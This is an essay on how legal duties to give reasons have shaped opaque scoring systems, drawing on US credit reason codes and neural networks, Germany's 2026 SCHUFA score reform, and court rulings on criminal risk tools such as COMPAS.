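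Zip codes were also the issue in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Company*. A white woman living in a mostly black neighbourhood sued after the oil company refused her a credit card because of where she lived. In November 1979 a federal court allowed the case to proceed and held that the Act forbids credit standards that have the effect of discriminating by race. If Amoco had cited only a low score, she would have had nothing to contest, but its stated reason exposed a hidden factor that the court was prepared to treat as discriminatory.

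Such cases were rare. The Department of Justice received complaints or other information about only 135 creditors in 1979, and worried that it was missing many violations. But lenders had noticed the law. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributed lenders' interest in statistical scoring partly to growing concern about discrimination. With a scorecard, a lender can read off the reasons for a decision instead of relying on a loan officer to reconstruct them afterwards. The duty to give reasons therefore probably helped scoring to replace human judgment.

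### One refusal, worked through

Suppose Ruth applies for a loan from a lender whose scorecard has four items and a cutoff of 150 points. The lender subtracts her points on each item from the maximum for that item.

| Item | Ruth's answer | Her points | Maximum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 85 percent | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 20 | 50 | 30 |
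| Late payments in past two years | One | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Total | | 130 | 240 | 110 |

Ruth is 20 points short, so the lender refuses her. It then ranks four factors by how far her points on each fall below the maximum, and turns each into a reason code, a short stated reason for the refusal. Her notice lists, in order, high card balances compared with her limits, a short time in her job, a recent late payment and a short credit history. The industry calls this method "points below maximum".

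The list is accurate, but it is less useful to Ruth than it looks. Suppose the scorecard gives 40 points for using between 30 and 70 percent of a card limit. Paying her balance down to 60 percent would earn Ruth 20 more points, just enough to pass. If one year in a job earns 35 points, waiting four months would bring her only to 145, and the lender would refuse her again. Once the late payment was more than two years old, she would have 155. Removing any one of her first three reasons would get her the loan, but removing the fourth would not, and a year in the job is not long enough to remove the second. Ruth can't work out from the notice which changes would be enough, because the lender does not have to disclose the points or the cutoff.

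The ranking also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant gets 42 points for card use, 27 for time in the job, 68 for late payments and 44 for the oldest account. Ruth scores 22, 7, 18 and 4 points below those averages, so the late payment moves up to second and time in the job drops to third. Both rankings describe the scorecard correctly, so an applicant's "principal reasons" are partly a matter of convention, even when anyone can follow the model.

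### Did the duty keep neural networks out?

A neural network passes the answers through layers of intermediate calculations instead of using a fixed table of points, so the effect of Ruth's late payment can depend on all her other answers. A lender that used one in the 1990s had no obvious way to produce her list of reasons.

Trinkle and Baldwin (2007) wrote in *Interpretable credit model development via artificial neural networks* that neural networks offered a better way to identify poor credit risks but "remain unused" because the law required lenders to explain their decisions. They tested whether they could interpret the networks well enough to give reasons. They concluded that lenders could use networks with caution, but probably would not until interpretation techniques became more robust and could handle networks with several layers.

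People in the industry later gave similar accounts. Turner and McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, wrote that lenders had built simple statistical models because they read the regulations as requiring models whose individual parts they could interpret. The Federal Reserve had stated that Regulation B required no particular method. Turner and McBurnett worked for Equifax, a credit bureau with a patented neural network to sell, so they had a motive to describe the older models as needlessly cautious. But the regulator, the CFPB, also suggested in its *Innovation spotlight* that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the adoption of AI, especially in decisions about whom to lend to.

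Card issuers accepted neural networks for detecting fraud, where they did not owe each customer a list of reasons. This suggests that the duty to give reasons may have discouraged their use in credit scoring, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. An issuer soon learns whether a suspicious purchase was fraudulent, while a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default.

The duty was probably not the whole explanation. "Unused" was probably too strong, since Rona-Tas listed neural networks among the methods that financial institutions already used, though he didn't say how many American lenders used them. The gain in accuracy was also often small. Rona-Tas compared published results for six kinds of model in five studies and found no consistent winner. In a related pattern that statisticians call the "flat maximum", large changes to the weights of a reasonably good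 model barely improve its predictions. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* examined whether, for this reason, ten credit unions could replace their own scorecards with one cheaper generic version.

Habit also favored traditional scorecards. According to Turner and McBurnett, the procedures for building them were entrenched, and both lenders and regulators understood them well. The industry had taken decades to accept even scorecards, though complexity was not a problem with them. Bank supervisors may have added to the caution by expecting banks to document and validate their models. But the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued their main guidance on this in 2011, so that guidance cannot explain what Trinkle and Baldwin saw in 2007.

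The duty to give reasons probably delayed neural networks in lending, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it alone kept them out. If a neural network available in 1995 had matched the accuracy of the real ones and its reasons had been as easy to extract as a scorecard's, some lenders would probably have bought it, given how much effort Equifax later put into building one. Many others would have waited, because a small improvement in prediction would not have justified replacing a system that worked.

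To the extent that the duty to give reasons kept lenders from using neural networks, it did so because the networks were opaque, not because anyone had found them inaccurate or unfair. Trinkle and Baldwin thought the networks were more accurate than the models in use.

### How lenders got reasons out of a neural network

Equifax introduced its solution in 2015. It constrains the network so that increasing the value of an item can move the score in only one direction. More late payments, for example, can never raise a score, whatever the applicant's other answers. The best value for each item is therefore at one end of its range, and the lender can measure how far the applicant is from it, much as Ruth's lender did.

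Without the constraint, a network can learn strange rules. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues trained two networks, one with the constraint and one without, to predict defaults on car loans to risky borrowers. Both used the same 56 items and a sample of 200,000 people. The unconstrained network raised one borrower's score as her overdue amount increased. The authors, all at Equifax, attributed this to overlap between the items. The two networks' lists of reasons differed in content or order 99.79 percent of the time.

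Two different models ought to produce different reasons, so that figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If a network really does raise scores for overdue debt, an absurd reason may describe it accurately. In that case the model is at fault, and the duty to give reasons has helped to expose the problem.

A better test of faithfulness is whether the reasons come from the model that made the decision. Some lenders proposed to explain a neural network with a second, simpler model. McBurnett and colleagues built a traditional statistical model from the same 30 items as one of their constrained networks. People who scored 400 on the network scored from 348 to 563 on the simpler model. For 95 percent of consumers, the two models gave different reasons or put them in a different order. For one consumer, the network's top reason was the number of her debts that had gone to collection agencies.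 The simpler model ranked her card balances first, but these were not among the network's top four reasons, so she could have paid down her cards and seen little or no improvement in her score. The researchers fitted the simpler model to defaults, however, and a model trained to imitate the network's scores might have come closer.

After-the-fact attribution methods work on the original model instead. The best known is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose that, under some network, Ruth's card balances alone would lower her score by 30 points, her new job alone would lower it by 10, and the two together would lower it by 60. If we count the balances first, they account for 30 points and the job for the other 30. If we count the job first, it accounts for 10 and the balances for 50. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 40 points to the balances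 and 20 to the job.

The method's main attraction is that these numbers add up to the 60 points Ruth lost. But they don't predict how many points she would regain by changing something. She would regain 50 points, not 40, if she cleared her balances, and 30, not 20, if she stayed longer in the job. The ranking is right here, but it may not be when many items interact.

The result also depends on the reference score. McBurnett and colleagues give the example of a consumer with 600 points. If her score is compared with an average of 675, some items count in her favour and others against her, so it is hard to say why a lender refused her. If it is compared with the maximum of 850, every item in a constrained network counts as a loss, and the lender can give the largest losses as reasons. Ruth's scorecard had the same ambiguity, so the problem isn't unique to machine learning.

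Constrained networks avoid some of these problems, because improving one item while the others stay the same never lowers the score. But items rarely change alone. For example, anyone who falls 60 days behind on a debt has first been 30 days behind. Turner and McBurnett argued that reason codes that treat such items as independent overemphasize unrelated matters, such as the age of the file, and underemphasize the underlying problem. They proposed combining related items and reporting one broader reason, such as delinquency.

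Lenders may lose little accuracy by constraining their models to meet the duty to give reasons. McBurnett and colleagues compared a constrained network with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, using data on 45,000 customers of a European lender. They measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. XGBoost scored 0.424 with 80 items and the constrained network 0.421 with 30. This is a single comparison by the company that sells the constrained network, so the result may not hold more widely.

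Lenders have begun to use machine learning, with or without constraints. The CFPB gave Upstart, a lender that uses it, a letter promising not to take certain enforcement action. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson wrote in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) that lenders were increasingly using it to decide who gets credit. By 2026 consumer lawyers described AI models that approve and price loans as an established part of the market. These accounts don't establish what share of American lending decisions machine learning now makes, or that it has displaced the traditional scorecard.

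### The 2022 circular and what remains of the duty

The CFPB's attitude has changed twice in a few years. In *Innovation spotlight*, it stressed that the rules were flexible. A lender could report an unintuitive factor without explaining it, and did not have to choose reasons from a standard list. But it acknowledged that the official examples of how to select reasons dated from 1982 and might not suit newer models.

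The CFPB took a much firmer position in its circular of June 2022. It stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB later added a note to its earlier article saying that the article's description of the duty was incomplete.

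The circular is about as clear an example as an official document could provide of restricting a technology because it is opaque. A lender could break the rule with a model that made no errors and treated every group alike. But the circular did not abolish opaque models, since a lender could still use a model of any complexity if it could extract accurate reasons from it.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons unrelated to algorithms. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone had relied on the documents enough to justify keeping them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty stayed in force because it comes from the Act and Regulation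 B. But the withdrawal removed an official statement that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons, and lenders had less reason to fear that the CFPB would act against them for using that excuse.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes, describes three main ones. The regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than another. It restricts fewer of the statements that discourage people from applying. Companies will also find it very hard to run special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to have the rule struck down.

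The new regulation leaves the section on refusal notices unchanged. Lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons, whatever kind of model they use, and must still keep their records. But the senators of 1976 wanted reasons mainly to discourage discrimination, and an applicant can now do less with them. A woman in the plaintiff's position in *Cherry v. Amoco* would still learn that her address counted against her. To win a discrimination claim under the new regulation, however, she would have to show that the company used addresses intending to disadvantage people by race, unless she could persuade a court that the CFPB had misread the Act or could rely on another law.

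## Why did Germany's main credit bureau replace its secret score?

In March 2026 SCHUFA, the bureau whose scores most German companies consult before they extend credit, began to replace a model that drew on a large store of data with one whose scores people can calculate by hand. It also published the points it assigns to each factor. American lenders may keep such points secret, though they must list their main reasons for refusing credit. SCHUFA still rates the same people for the same purposes, so opacity is easier to separate from other possible causes of the change than it is when a society abandons a technology.

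### The old score

SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). People regularly face a credit check even when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract. German banks own most of the company, according to a newspaper report republished by BIIA, a trade association.

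The previous generation of scores dated from 2016. SCHUFA used data such as earlier defaults and current borrowing to place each person in a statistical group with people who had had similar records in the past. The resulting score was a percentage representing the chance that the person would pay. SCHUFA had six versions of the score, for different kinds of bank and for sectors such as telecommunications and retail. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, gives about 250 data attributes, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives about 100 criteria. BIIA's report refers to 250 possible criteria, so the lower figure may include only those in use.

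Consumers who asked for their score received a seventh number, the "basic score", which was not the one companies saw. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who requested his data in 2023. SCHUFA had answered several queries about him from one bank with probabilities ranging from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and its letter to him did not explain why they differed.

Most of this opacity was secrecy, since SCHUFA could have published its weights at any time. But publication alone would have left the score opaque to most of the people SCHUFA rated, because a table of 100 or more weights, with rules for forming comparison groups, would have meant little to them.

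### How the formula lost its protection

For years, German law let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a claim by a woman who had been denied a car loan because SCHUFA had passed on wrong information. The court held that she could learn which of her data had gone into the score, but not the weights or the comparison groups, because the formula was a trade secret.

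The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people stronger rights when it took effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA's answer to both was that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) compares the result to ping-pong, because the bank referred rejected customers to SCHUFA and SCHUFA referred them back.

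After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA again pleaded trade secrecy. The EU Court of Justice ended that defence on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, only the bank, which did not know SCHUFA's formula, would have had to explain the score.

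The second ruling, C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she had to be able to understand which of her data the bureau had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the computation would meet this requirement, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

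The court ruled that a credit bureau need not reveal its trade secrets to the customer, but cannot refuse an explanation just by invoking them. The bureau must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. The blanket protection Germany gave the formula in 2014 does not fit with this ruling.

The two rulings made a complicated score more of a burden for SCHUFA, which might now have to explain it in plain language to anyone the score had harmed. They did not require a simpler model. Publishing its points would not exempt SCHUFA from Article 22, because a readable score also counts as an automated decision if banks rely heavily on it.

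### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA launched the new score for consumers on 17 March 2026. The score adds up the points a person gets on twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. People can see their data and their score in a free online account, and the score is now the same one companies receive.

A clean payment record is worth the most, at 264 points. According to Huertas, someone who has just settled a recorded default gets 100 points, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. Anyone with an unsettled default gets no score. Expatica, a guide for foreigners in Germany, lists some of the other criteria, including time at the current address, recent instalment loans and the remaining term of existing loans.

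Suppose Lena settled an overdue bill a year ago. In the past twelve months she has applied for a credit card three times, months apart, and she got her first card five months ago. She has had a current account with an overdraft for 21 years, and one online shop has checked her credit. She has the best possible record on the other seven criteria.

| Criterion | Lena's record | Her points | Maximum |
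|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | One, settled a year ago | 135 | 264 |
| Inquiries for current accounts and credit cards, past year | Three | 0 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | One | 99 | 99 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 5 months | 0 | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 21 years | 69 | 69 |
| Seven other criteria | Best on each | 369 | 369 |
| Total | | 672 | 999 |

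Much of Lena's loss came from bank inquiries. SCHUFA gives no points for three or more, but it counts several within 28 days as one, so she would have kept some of the 117 points if she had sent all her applications within 28 days. She can also work out that if she pays her bills and applies for nothing for a year, she will regain the 117 points and get 17 more because her default will be older. Her score would then be at least 806, plus any points her card earns as it ages. Ruth, the American applicant, could not have calculated her future score from her four reason codes.

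Unlike the old score, the new one is readable, although few people could keep all twelve criteria in mind. Its weights are also different. SCHUFA says it halved the weight of inquiries, from 40 percent in the old bank score to about 20 percent. The new figure matches the published points, in which the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999.

### What lenders gave up

Dropping most of the data might have made the predictions worse. SCHUFA says, according to Huertas, that accuracy remains high and that tests by business customers confirmed this, but Huertas gives no error rates. Checking this independently would require the repayment records of people scored by both the old and new models.

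Some indirect evidence suggests that the new score is not much less accurate than the old one. SCHUFA calculated that 83 percent of consumers would stay in the same score class, 9 percent would move up and 8 percent would move down. If those shares hold for all 68 million people, more than five million moved down. The two models mostly agree, as the flat maximum would predict, though this doesn't show that either is right. The banks that own SCHUFA also use its scores in lending, so they would have had good reason to block a much worse one.

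But companies have been slow to switch. They could test the new score from April 2025, and later that year about two-thirds of SCHUFA's largest customers had agreed to adopt it. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had changed over. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they can switch, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, Lena's bank may use a different score from the one she adds up.

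SCHUFA also kept some less readable products. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that it had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Hesse puts its use at about 300 queries a week. Some large customers can also buy extra data from a pool of 40 items, such as the number of loans a person has. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in a trade magazine, accused SCHUFA of squandering trust but defended the banks' need for more than one score. It argued that a bank would have a bigger problem if it judged a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one was meant to replace the six industry scores.

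Lenders also use their own information. A study summarised by idw, a German science news service, found that bureau data matter less when a bank already knows the applicant, and that a recorded default influences the decision more than the score does. Regional banks also consider other factors, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*. A customer may therefore understand her SCHUFA score completely and still not know why a bank refused her. This probably made the reform easier for banks to accept, because they could simplify the shared score and keep their own models.

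### What people complained about afterwards

Complaints after disclosure can help show whether opacity was the real grievance. On 18 June 2026 vzbv published an analysis of complaints that people had brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. Advisers had described especially striking cases in detail, and vzbv looked for common themes. It said this method cannot show how often such problems occur, either among people seeking advice or in the population.

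Many of the complaints were about the criteria, such as losing points for moving home, switching to a cheaper bank or never having needed a credit card. One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks. SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, according to the consumer guide Biallo (2026), but a 22-year-old cannot have had a credit card for the 15 years needed to earn full points.

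The new score awards points for a long history with banks, but not for money in the bank. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts was angry about his score of 695 out of 999. If he had no recorded defaults, he lost all 304 points on the other eleven criteria.

These people objected that the model was nonintuitive, as Capon had about American scorecards. Publishing the points let people see exactly what they were objecting to, but it could not resolve the objection.

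Others still complained that the score was opaque. Their scores had fallen at the changeover although their finances had not changed, and some who asked SCHUFA why received only general information or no reply. A published table should have made such questions easier to answer, so some of the trouble may have arisen because the old and new scales cannot be compared directly. The vzbv study cannot show whether complaints about opacity became rarer, because vzbv selected striking cases from the first three months.

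The vzbv noted that SCHUFA was already working on a solution to one problem, which is that people who switch providers can look like newcomers even if they have been loyal customers of several banks. This apparent unfairness comes partly from data protection rules meant to protect the same people, which may prevent SCHUFA from counting an old contract indefinitely.

### The law after the launch

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of the man with the unexplained percentages and on three similar cases. A lower court had ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the most influential criteria. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent the case back, because the lower court had not examined whether the score had harmed him. The ruling entitles people to an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied heavily on the score when deciding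 about a contract with them.

Pfitzer points out that the judges also made it easier to prove that a score was responsible for a decision. German courts had disagreed about what proof was needed. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for scores relies on them. A few months later, OLG München (2025) demanded concrete evidence from the claimant. Now a claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. SCHUFA must then rebut the presumption that the score was responsible. If it cannot, it has to explain its criteria, their weights and any obvious oddities, and it cannot refuse by appealing to trade secrecy in general terms.

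Hubrig welcomed the rule on proof but objected that people can now examine the system only after it has harmed them. This hardly matters for the new standard score, because anyone can see the points. It matters more for the mortgage score and for other bureaus that have not published theirs.

Parliament had meanwhile passed section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026. The section regulates which kinds of data a score may use and what bureaus must disclose, according to *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's written answer to members of parliament. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most since the section took effect on 20 November. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had supported the aim of giving companies legal certainty after C-634/21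 but opposed the draft's complete ban on address data. Such limits on data address more than opacity, since they would apply even to a score that everyone understood.

### Did SCHUFA jump or was it pushed?

SCHUFA gives two main reasons for the change. It says its 2016 scores had become outdated because people now take out more small loans and use more comparison websites. It also says people want transparency and control over their data. The first reason explains why SCHUFA needed a new model, but not why it chose one with only twelve criteria, since it could have updated the old model and kept it secret.

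Some evidence suggests that the second reason was sincere, or at least that SCHUFA cared about its reputation before the courts intervened. When activists launched a campaign in 2018 to reconstruct the secret formula, SCHUFA called the campaign misleading and a threat to data protection. Its attitude softened after Tanja Birkholz became chief executive around 2020. In 2022 SCHUFA introduced an online score simulator as part of what it called a transparency campaign. Basic Thinking (2022), a technology blog, described the simulator as superficial and the transparency campaign as an attempt to improve the company's image. Both EU rulings came later, although the first case had already reached the court in 2021.

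But the simulator left the secret score in place, and SCHUFA replaced it only after the first ruling. Companies began testing the new score sixteen months after that ruling and only about five weeks after the second, which came too late to have prompted the new score's development. Huertas notes that SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary, while commentators think the rulings made greater transparency practically unavoidable.

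Both accounts are partly right. SCHUFA did more than the law required, since no court had ordered it to publish every weight to everyone or to cut the number of criteria. But a company that expects to explain its score to many rejected customers can save itself trouble by using one that needs little explanation. Public criticism probably started the reform, and the prospect of having to explain individual scores probably led SCHUFA to move from a simulator to a new model. Both pressures had limits, since SCHUFA introduced the mortgage score while it was preparing the readable one.

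Opacity was probably the main reason SCHUFA replaced the old score. If that score had been just as accurate but easy to understand, SCHUFA might have updated its weights, but it would have had little reason to discard so much data. No court had found the old score inaccurate, and SCHUFA says the new one is similarly reliable. The unexplained jump from 2 to 22 percent may have hidden a defect, but nobody has shown that it did. Lenders could also accept the change easily, as long as they kept their own models and could buy more data for large loans.

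## How have criminal courts treated secret software?

Judges in criminal cases have usually allowed secret software, sometimes with conditions. If Chesterman is right that opacity matters most where an institution owes people reasons, criminal courts should accept such software less readily than almost any other institution. They are supposed to give reasons and let defendants answer the evidence, and they can send people to prison, which is more serious than the loan or phone contract someone might be refused over a bad SCHUFA score.

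### Eric Loomis's risk score

In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting. He said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge ordered a background report, which included his scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff supervise and treat offenders.

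COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview. It rates three risks from one to ten on a bar chart: misconduct while awaiting trial, any new crime, and a violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and gave him six years in prison and five under supervision.

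Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program weighed his answers. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on secret risk scores. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three arguments, all based on the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure.

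- **Accuracy.** Loomis had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check a secret calculation. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes or pointed to other facts that made the score look wrong.
- **Individual treatment.** COMPAS predicts how groups of similar people behave, so Loomis argued that it could not support a sentence tailored to him. The court agreed that a score could not decide a sentence alone, but held that a judge could consider it alongside other facts. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases.
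- **Gender.** Loomis objected that the program took his sex into account. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the formula was secret. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it.

No justice dissented, but the court did restrict COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every background report that contains COMPAS scores must carry five warnings:

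1. Northpointe has invoked its trade secret to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
4. The program compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
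5. Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Only the warning about the trade secret concerns opacity; the other four would apply even if the program's formula were public. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the sentencing judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

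### Can a judge discount a score made in secret?

The Wisconsin court's response on accuracy is incomplete, because Loomis could check the answers but not how the program scored them. Even if the count of 12 arrests was correct, he could not argue that the program gave them too much weight, because he did not know whether they had raised his score from 7 to 8 or from 3 to 8.

The warnings leave the judge with a similar problem. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, predicted that they would not work. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race doesn't learn how serious those questions are, or whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. The comment added that courts and reformers were urging judges to use such tools, and that people tend to stay close to the first number they see, even a poor one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson,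 who agreed with the result, admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief.

A judge could discount a score without seeing the formula. Suppose Wisconsin had followed several thousand of its own offenders and found that police rearrested 55 percent of those who scored 8, when the national figures implied 70 percent. A judge would then know roughly how much to discount a score of 8. Wisconsin had not done this ordinary validation, and that was a bigger obstacle than the trade secret. The formula would still matter to a defendant with unusual circumstances, who needs to know whether the program took them into account.

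Outsiders had already tested COMPAS in this way. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians soon showed that both claims could be true, and that an imperfect score generally cannot treat two groups equally in both respects when one is rearrested more often than the other. This argument did not require access to the formula, and it did more to make COMPAS notorious than the trade secret did.

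No published study seems to have compared Wisconsin sentences before and after the warnings. Research from other states suggests that judges defer to scores less than the Harvard comment feared. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the change had only a small effect on how many defendants went free, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often disregarded recommendations, based on a risk score, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Both states used simple point systems, so the judges were acting on their own views about whom to lock up rather than resisting secrecy.

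### Rulings and laws that went further

A year after *Loomis*, the Kansas Court of Appeals was stricter in *State v. Walls* (2017). A trial judge had used a risk questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, to place John Walls on more intensive probation. Walls asked to see the completed questionnaire and received only a cover page summarising his scores. The appeal court held that this denied him a fair chance to challenge the information behind the decision, and ordered a new sentencing hearing.

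The ruling is a clear example of a court objecting to opacity without first finding a mistake. But Walls had asked for less than Loomis, who had his answers and wanted the formula. The questionnaire has 54 items that an interviewer scores and adds up, and Walls wanted to see his own answers and points. The Kansas judges also left the questionnaire in use, provided that defendants could see the results.

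In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered tools that were not secret in the same way. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the prison service assessed him with five psychological and statistical tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The service had known of this concern since 2000. The majority held that it broke a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had to investigate whether the tools were biased and, depending on what it found, might have to stop using them. Publishing the scoring rules would not have satisfied the judges, who wanted the tools validated.

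Some legislatures have passed laws to limit this secrecy. Since 2019 Idaho has required the makers of pretrial risk tools to open their data and records to public inspection, and barred them from using trade secrecy to resist disclosure in a lawsuit. Defendants there may also review the calculations behind their own scores. Illinois, which abolished cash bail in 2023, lets judges consult a validated tool but forbids them to refuse release on that basis alone. Defence lawyers must receive the scoring system, and defendants may challenge its validity. Loomis would have won his argument about disclosure under such a law.

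In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress likewise required the Justice Department to publish the risk tool that helps decide which federal prisoners can earn early release. National Public Radio reported in 2022 that the published tool, PATTERN, had still put about 14,000 prisoners in the wrong risk category. The department corrected the tool and kept using it.

People who have rejected risk scores altogether have mostly objected to bias or to prediction itself. In 2020 Californians voted by about 56 to 44 percent against a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, paid for much of the campaign against it, and some civil rights groups opposed it because they thought the algorithms would be biased. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted risk tools for years, withdrew its support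 the same year because the tools relied on data shaped by racial inequality. It made no exception for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool with nine factors and published weights, so opacity was probably not its main objection.

The European Union went further in February 2025, when its AI Act began to prohibit systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The stated reason was the presumption of innocence, which requires that people be judged on what they have done. The ban also applies to fully readable systems. In the United States, risk scores remained common in bail, sentencing and parole in 2025, and no state appears to have abandoned them simply because their formulas were secret.

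### A rule short enough to memorise

Northpointe's secret formula, COMPAS, was no more accurate than a simple, readable one in a 2018 study, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the Broward County records to write short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, giving each one's sex, age and criminal history. They showed these to 400 people recruited online, who each judged 50 defendants. The pooled answers, 20 for each defendant, correctly predicted whether the defendant would be rearrested within two years 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. A simple statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions also scored about 67 percent.

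The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues found an even simpler alternative. Their program searched for the best short list of rules and produced one that predicts a rearrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no rearrest for everyone else, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. A man with Loomis's record would almost certainly meet the last condition. His lawyer could then have disputed whether old arrests should count for so much, which he could not do from the bar chart.

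Dressel and Farid had reported that the program used up to 137 pieces of information. Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, replied that this exaggerated the program's complexity, since only six went into the risk score and the rest were used to assess offenders' needs. The company was defending its product's accuracy, but its reply also implied that it could have published a fairly short formula.

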